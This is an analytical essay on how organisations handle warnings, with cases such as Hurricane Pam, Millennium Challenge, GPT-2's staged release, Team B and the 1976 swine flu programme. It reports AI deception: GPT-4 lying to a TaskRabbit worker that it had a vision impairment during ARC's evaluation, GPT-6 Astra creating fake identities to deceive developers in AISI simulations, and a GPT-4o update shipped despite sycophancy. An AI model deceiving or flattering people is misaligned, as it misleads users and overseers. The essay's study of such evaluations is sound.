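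In 1998 a hurricane heading for New Orleans turned away at the last moment, and Louisiana's emergency planners began to ask what would have happened if it hadn't. In August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan, but FEMA did not respond at the time. The work began a year later and was repeatedly interrupted by budget problems, disagreements over its scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

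The money for an exercise arrived in March 2004 and had to be spent by September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these planners had so little time that they decided to use the exercise to write the plan. FEMA thought their first proposal was too expensive, so the planners dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans already covered.

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent eight days planning the response to a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. The scenario predicted widespread flooding, 67,000 deaths and 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after the storm. Two weeks later they had a 120-page draft plan. A follow-up session planned for September did not take place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of what it eventually committed to the project. At the next session,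 in July 2005, participants said they had done less than a tenth of the transport planning. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. A session on medical care ended on 24 August, five days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore.

Katrina killed more than 1,500 people. The exercise had overestimated the deaths about fortyfold, but it was right about what officials needed to prepare for. The draft plan also helped rescue crews, who used its method of taking people by boat or helicopter to the nearest high ground, from which others were to drive them to medical stations. In many cases no transport came, and people waited for days without food or water. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported that state and local officials told senators the exercise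 had still reduced the damage.

Officials therefore believed Hurricane Pam's findings overall, and two days before landfall FEMA warned in its own briefing that Katrina would be worse. But no one arranged enough buses, even though the warning about transport was specific and reached every level of government, and nobody had evidence against it. The Senate committee pointed out that Louisiana could also have paid the $15,000 itself.

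Terrorism dominated the government's planning in 2004, and only two of the more than 200 homeland security exercises that year were hurricane drills (PBS, 2006). That explains why money was scarce, but it doesn't justify delaying the work over such a small sum. FEMA's director also said he had told the White House several times that his agency could not handle a catastrophe and needed more money and staff, according to additional views published with *Hurricane Katrina*. He said this after the agency had failed, so he had a reason to stress those warnings.

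### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that combined computer simulation with real troops. Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ideas about fast warfare based on superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red force, which represented a hostile power in the Gulf, against a blue force representing the United States.

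Van Riper attacked first, with missiles launched from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), the attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. The controllers then refloated the fleet. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) says they counted only four ships as destroyed, because they worked backwards from the number of ships the blue force needed to carry on.

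From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers had the red force switch on its air-defence radars so that the blue force could find and destroy them. A week later, when the blue force lacked the strength to capture four islands, the controllers told the red force to script a surrender on two of them.

The game produced two warnings. The early attack suggested that cheap weapons and surprise could cripple a fleet. Van Riper then warned in his report that the rest of the game had proved nothing about the new ideas, because from 29 July the blue force no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt.

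#### Was the fleet really vulnerable?

At a press briefing that September, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave reasons to discount the sinking (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, so the simulation had moved its fleet close to the enemy's shore. The navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. Staff had also turned off the simulated ships' automatic defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

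These are serious flaws, but Van Riper's report describes a partial check of their effect. The software had not let the blue force's missiles shoot down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer recounted the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles and found that the fleet would have lost one fewer ship. He did not correct for missiles from land or sea, or for the fleet's position, so the true losses remain uncertain.

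#### Was it wrong to start again?

Refloating the ships was defensible because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and their transport planes were available for only 36 hours. AI developers do much the same when they patch a model and continue testing. The restart becomes a problem only if people report the second result without mentioning the first.

Zenko reports that senior officials told the press the game had validated every major concept. Kernan was more careful in his briefing, saying that only two of the four main ideas were going forward and that one of the others, which combined military force with other kinds of pressure, "ain't ready yet". But he firmly denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

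The final report by U.S. Joint Forces Command opens by calling the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Yet Zenko quotes a later passage, which says that "the end state was scripted" and that this guaranteed a blue victory. Van Riper was right about that, although he had doubted the new ideas from the start and wanted to expose their weaknesses. He gave senior leaders six copies of his own report and told Zenko that he never got a reply. His report became public in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested its release.

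The command overruled the second warning during the game. Many in the navy did not believe the first, the sinking of the fleet, but B. B. Bell, the general who lost the fleet, called it a disaster from which everyone had learned. He estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the best-known explanation of why warnings are missed. American officials had many signals that Japan was about to attack, but these arrived among a much larger amount of irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. People can easily pick out the signals afterwards because they know what happened.

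Betts puts more of the blame on the people who receive warnings. He thinks most major failures happen because leaders dismiss a correct estimate, often because it conflicts with what they already believe. An earlier false alarm can make this worse. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, wrongly expected an attack in May 1973, and when he was right that October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues. Betts also thinks reforms weaken over time and most remedies create new problems. A CIA-published review of his later work supports his criticism of people who hope to prevent failures by improving analysts' procedures.

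Other failures happen after everyone has accepted the warning. Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence* treats good analysis and its proper use by policymakers as separate requirements for handling a crisis, and an organisation can meet one without the other. An agency may have skilled people who find problems but no one with the time, money or authority to fix them.

This gap between warning and response best explains the aviation red team and Hurricane Pam cases. In both, the warning was clear and the recipients believed it. Better analysis would have made little difference, because nobody at the FAA had to make sure that problems got fixed, and the hurricane planners kept running out of money.

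Betts's account best fits Millennium Challenge. Its leaders wanted to show that the new ideas worked, and when the red force made that difficult, they changed the exercise. Kernan had real practical reasons for restarting it, but those reasons don't explain why officials later claimed so much for it.

Wohlstetter's account partly fits GPT-4o, since the testers' unease was one faint signal among hundreds. But the noise she describes is mostly random, while users' approval was consistently misleading. A company can average out random noise by collecting more data, but more ratings from people who enjoy flattery will only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

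### What would have changed the outcome

Most organisations have the resources for three remedies. A *named owner* is one person who must make sure that someone fixes the problem. A *written reply* is a required explanation from whoever rejects a warning to the people who raised it. A *pre-agreed trigger* is a result that starts a set response, as in an if-then commitment. The table gives estimates of how much each would have helped.

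| Case | Named owner | Written reply | Pre-agreed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Little | Probably a lot | A lot, but with many false alarms |
| Aviation red team | A lot, with power to order retests | Little | A lot, if repeated failures brought penalties |
| Hurricane Pam | A lot, with a budget | Little | Little without buses |
| Millennium Challenge | Little | Some | A lot, if set before the game |

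OpenAI already had people responsible for the launch, so naming one of them as responsible would have added little. But to write a reply, they would have had to ask the testers what felt off, and someone might then have recognised the sycophancy that staff had been discussing. They would also have had to explain why users' ratings resolved the concern. A rule that any tester's unease must stop a release would also have caught this update, but it would have delayed many harmless ones if odd-feeling models are as common as Interconnects AI suggests.

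The FAA sent letters to airlines, but screeners kept missing test bombs. To get the problem fixed, whoever was responsible for the finding would have needed the power to send the red team back and to penalise airlines that failed again. The Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport security after the September 11 attacks, set up a system for tracking recommendations and chasing late responses. Dzakovic acknowledged that the new agency shared test results well, but he doubted that it could make sure problems got fixed.

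At the July 2005 session of the Hurricane Pam planning exercise, participants agreed on a trigger that required 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a hurricane struck. Katrina came ashore early on 29 August, so the buses should have been ready early on the 27th, but a contractor was still hurriedly delivering the draft transport plan to FEMA that day. A trigger works only if someone has already secured the resources it requires. AI developers face the same problem if their policies require a safeguard they haven't built.

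Before Millennium Challenge began, its planners could have written down which results would count against their ideas and promised to publish the outcome of the first battle even if they had to restart. Kernan could then have refloated the ships without any argument about what the game had shown. A written reply to Van Riper would have come too late to save the test, but it might have made officials more careful about what they claimed afterwards.

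All of these remedies can decay, as Betts warns. In 2012 the Special Counsel wrote to the White House and Congress about seven whistleblower cases at the FAA, several of them years old. Staff kept raising safety problems because the agency had not made the corrections it promised (Insurance Journal, 2012). OpenAI's reform has a better record so far. In May 2025 the company promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its measurements looked good, and 16 months later it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. But that model had failed formal tests, and a failed test is much easier to act on than a tester's feeling that something is off.

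## Warnings that were given too much weight

People give a warning too much weight when they respond more strongly than the evidence at the time justifies. The outcome alone can't show whether they did this. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution against a severe danger can be right even when the danger is probably not real. It is another case of hindsight bias to conclude that people overreacted just because nothing happened.

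The better a precaution works, the less the absence of harm shows whether it was needed. Suppose a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, and a precaution stops 90 percent of real dangers. If no harm follows, the chance that the danger was real falls only to about 18 percent, because harm was unlikely either way. If the precaution stops only half of real dangers, the absence of harm lowers the chance to about 11 percent.

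After a precaution is taken, reviewers can only tell a false alarm from an averted danger with evidence that the precaution couldn't have affected, such as what happened where nobody took it, or an enemy's own records.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the training data and code.

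The main evidence of danger was the quality of the text. OpenAI had picked the samples by hand, and said the model took a few tries to write a good one and succeeded about half the time on familiar subjects. It did not estimate how likely misuse was, or how much the model would save a propagandist who could already hire writers. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, called its decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

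According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved to a "staged release" only in May. It published a 117-million-parameter model in February, a 345-million-parameter model in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model in November.

In August OpenAI reported that it had found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 then available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model (*How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises the findings). Its research partners found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. This makes the absence of known misuse less reassuring, because a search for such text may miss much of it.

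The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company's decision to withhold the model. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth, and that developers had to get used to weighing the effects of what they publish. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity and objected that outsiders couldn't check a model they didn't have. Other groups' replications show that withholding the model gave limited protection, but some of those groups also chose to release theirs in stages, so OpenAI's example had some influence.

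GPT-2 is at most a mild case of a warning given too much weight. The public alarm went further than the evidence, but OpenAI's response, a staged release, was limited and easy to reverse. OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later, after the alarm had faded. Staged release works only while the developer controls the model files. The image generator Stable Diffusion also began with restricted access in 2022, but someone leaked the model 12 days later.

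### The CAPTCHA story

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described one episode from these tests. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker gave it the answer.

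#### What the testers did

The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help GPT-4 had. The testers told it in the prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher followed its instructions for what to type and click, then described the results in text.

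GPT-4 offered $20 for the job, and the worker opened the account. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, which GPT-4 proposed to hand to a second copy of itself that would have been just as stuck. The researcher replaced this idea with the reasoning that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one puzzle and asked about robots only after the site presented another. After the lie, the worker solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page. The researcher ended the test there, before GPT-4 had logged in.

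#### How people retold it

Later versions omit most of this. ISPR's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024) says that GPT-4 contacted a TaskRabbit worker itself, and that the incident demonstrated the equivalent of a "theory of mind", an understanding of what other people think. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) mentions that GPT-4 was following a suggestion, but still treats the excuse as demonstrating the generality and agency that an artificial general intelligence should have.

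In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) correct the early press coverage by pointing to the "heavy human scaffolding" in the transcript, though they note that GPT-4 still chose to lie. They also conclude that GPT-4 was fully capable of getting people to do things for it, which is a lot to infer from one paid worker.

The lie was a real finding, because nobody had written that excuse for the model. But it was less spontaneous than it sounds, because the testers had given GPT-4 the name Mary Brown and it was already posing as her when the worker asked. One run can't show how often GPT-4 would lie, or whether it would have told the truth without a false identity. ARC could have learned both by repeating the conversation a few dozen times, with and without the name, with colleagues playing the worker.

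People who retold the finding gave it too much weight, much more than the testers did. ARC deliberately helped the model past small obstacles to explore abilities just beyond its reach, which is a sensible way to look for early signs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* warned readers that its examples were "cherry picked" and stated that the model was ineffective at replicating itself. OpenAI released GPT-4, and ARC Evals wrote in a later report that it thought casual users were highly unlikely to bring the model close to self-replication without further training.

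The worry behind the CAPTCHA story has since become more serious. In AISI's 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. That finding deserves weight because AISI could compare the model's rate of unauthorised attacks with those of earlier models, but it doesn't make the CAPTCHA evidence any stronger.

### Team B

In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the US president believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let outsiders study the agencies' secret data and write rival estimates. Three groups, known together as Team B, did so. Two dealt with technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims and caused most of the controversy.

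The group had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates held. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) includes excerpts from the group's report. Pipes and his colleagues accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. They concluded that those leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. They focused on what the Soviet Union was striving for, "without trying to assess their chances of success".

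#### What the archives showed

Soviet documents later gave historians evidence that no American precaution could have altered. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that US estimates had substantially exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviet Union could not have launched a successful first strike, and the data strongly suggest that it never tried to acquire the ability. Podvig criticizes American estimates in general, but the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, addresses Team B directly. She found that some of the CIA figures Team B attacked were already too high, and that growth in Soviet military spending had begun to slow just as Team B was writing of an intense build-up.

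The Soviets made a similar mistake. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all the former officials said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Worst-case estimates are especially risky between rivals, because each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack.

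#### The defence

Team B's supporters had a reasonable complaint. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), Senator Malcolm Wallop pointed out that official estimates had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match America's number of missiles, then that it was unlikely to exceed it by much, and had been wrong both times. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan added that an exercise examining why earlier estimates were too low needed people who disagreed with those estimates. He thought a similar team would have been useful in 1962, after the "missile gap", an earlier scare about Soviet weapons.

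*Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, describes Team B as part of a longer shift in American thinking away from the idea that nuclear war is simply mutual suicide. The National Institute for Public Policy still credits Team B with exposing habits of mind that distort American assessments today.

The committee declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. It praised the two technical groups, whose discussions with the official analysts had been productive, but found that the choice of members for the group on Soviet aims had predetermined the outcome. Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was right about that, but the committee's criticism concerns how much a reader should learn from an estimate. If a group would have written an alarming report whether or not the Soviet Union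 was planning to win a nuclear war, the fact that it wrote one is no evidence either way. Readers can judge such a report only by its arguments and data.

Any red team's job is to build the strongest case it can, and that case misleads people who read it as a forecast. Senator Gary Hart saw a use for worst-case analysis but wanted the official estimate to state what was likely to happen.

Team B's influence is harder to judge. After leaks, a newspaper reported that the exercise had turned the official estimate around, which the committee called incorrect. Moynihan observed in 1978 that the group's view of Soviet intentions had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. But the Soviet build-up was real and would have worried people without Team B. Treating a possible Soviet intention as an established one gave the warning more weight than the evidence of 1976 supported.

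### The swine flu programme

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a type of flu virus normally found in pigs. One died, about a dozen others became seriously ill, and blood tests later suggested that around 230 had been infected. Specialists had good reason to worry because the virus spread from person to person, it seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under fifty had any immunity to it.

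On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and vaccination began on 1 October. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in total.

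The swine flu virus never caused an outbreak beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination can't explain this, because the virus had gone about eight months without spreading further before civilians first received the vaccine. Swine flu is therefore a much clearer false alarm than GPT-2.

The injuries don't prove that the March decision was wrong. Nobody knew of the side effect then, and in a real pandemic it would have been a small harm compared with the harm prevented. David Sencer, who ran the federal Centers for Disease Control in 1976, still argued thirty years later that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little.

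#### Making the vaccine and giving it

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They faulted officials for deciding more than they had to in March. Manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, so the government had to order it early, but it could have waited until the vaccine was ready to decide whether to inject people. Ford's announcement combined the two decisions.

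Invented numbers show why they should be separate. Suppose making the vaccine costs 1 and giving it to everyone costs another 1, including side effects. If a pandemic comes, vaccinating people beforehand averts a loss of 40. Keeping the vaccine in store until an outbreak starts averts only 30, because some people fall ill before they get it. With *p* as the probability of a pandemic, the average net benefits are:

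- vaccinate everyone in advance: 40*p* − 2
- make the vaccine and store it: 30*p* − 1 − *p*, or 29*p* − 1

Storing the vaccine is better than doing nothing once *p* passes about 3 percent, and giving it in advance is better still once *p* passes about 9 percent. A government that put the chance at 10 percent in March should have ordered the vaccine. If the chance had dropped to 4 percent by October, after a southern winter without swine flu, it should have kept the vaccine in storage.

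The answer depends on how fast flu spreads. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that an outbreak would outrun any campaign that began after it. If stored vaccine averted a loss of only 10, then once the vaccine was made, giving it in advance would be better than stockpiling it whenever *p* was above about 3 percent. That was a serious argument, but it required an estimate of *p*, and the president was told of a strong possibility without being given a number.

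Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, asked in March at what point officials should stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. The committee never settled on an answer, so months of good news had no agreed effect on the plan. In August, a deadly outbreak in Philadelphia that people at first feared was swine flu helped push Congress to pass a law protecting the manufacturers from lawsuits. The outbreak turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, which is caused by bacteria.

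AI developers can separate the same two decisions. They can build and test a biology filter when a model crosses an alert threshold, and apply it to all users only if later tests justify blocking their questions. Waiting is safer than it was with flu if the model is unreleased, because developers control when the public gets it. Waiting is less safe once the model is in use, or if someone might steal its files.

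### What the cases have in common

| | GPT-2 | CAPTCHA story | Team B | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the danger | None given | None given | None given | "Possible", without a number |
| Comparison | None at first, later with newspaper articles | None | A rival official estimate, with no neutral judge | Countries that waited |
| Vivid example | Hand-picked samples | The lie | None; it argued from a broad pattern | A soldier's death and the memory of 1918 |
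| Date for review | Six months, which OpenAI kept | None | None | None |

The most consistent fault in these warnings is the lack of a probability. People who hear a terrible outcome described in detail tend to respond to how bad it would be, and without a number nobody can show them that they are overreacting. A comparison would have helped most with the CAPTCHA story, for the same reason that uplift studies need a group without the model. In the swine flu case, the comparison was available by late summer, but officials had no plan to use it.

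Warnings without a review date can last for decades. In 1960 US Air Force intelligence warned that the next 24 months would be critical because the Soviet Union might sense an advantage and press it. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the period ended in the Cuban missile crisis, but that crisis arose from Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down. For the next thirty years, the Air Force still repeated in most estimates its broader claim that Soviet leaders were seeking decisive superiority.

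These faults also appear in warnings that proved right. OpenAI gave no probability when it first warned about Astra's hacking ability, which further tests confirmed. The Hurricane Pam exercise covered a single worst-case scenario, yet New Orleans needed the buses. Because even a warning with all four faults may be true, decision-makers who receive such a warning have reason to start with steps they can reverse, and to write down which result, by which date, would make them stop.
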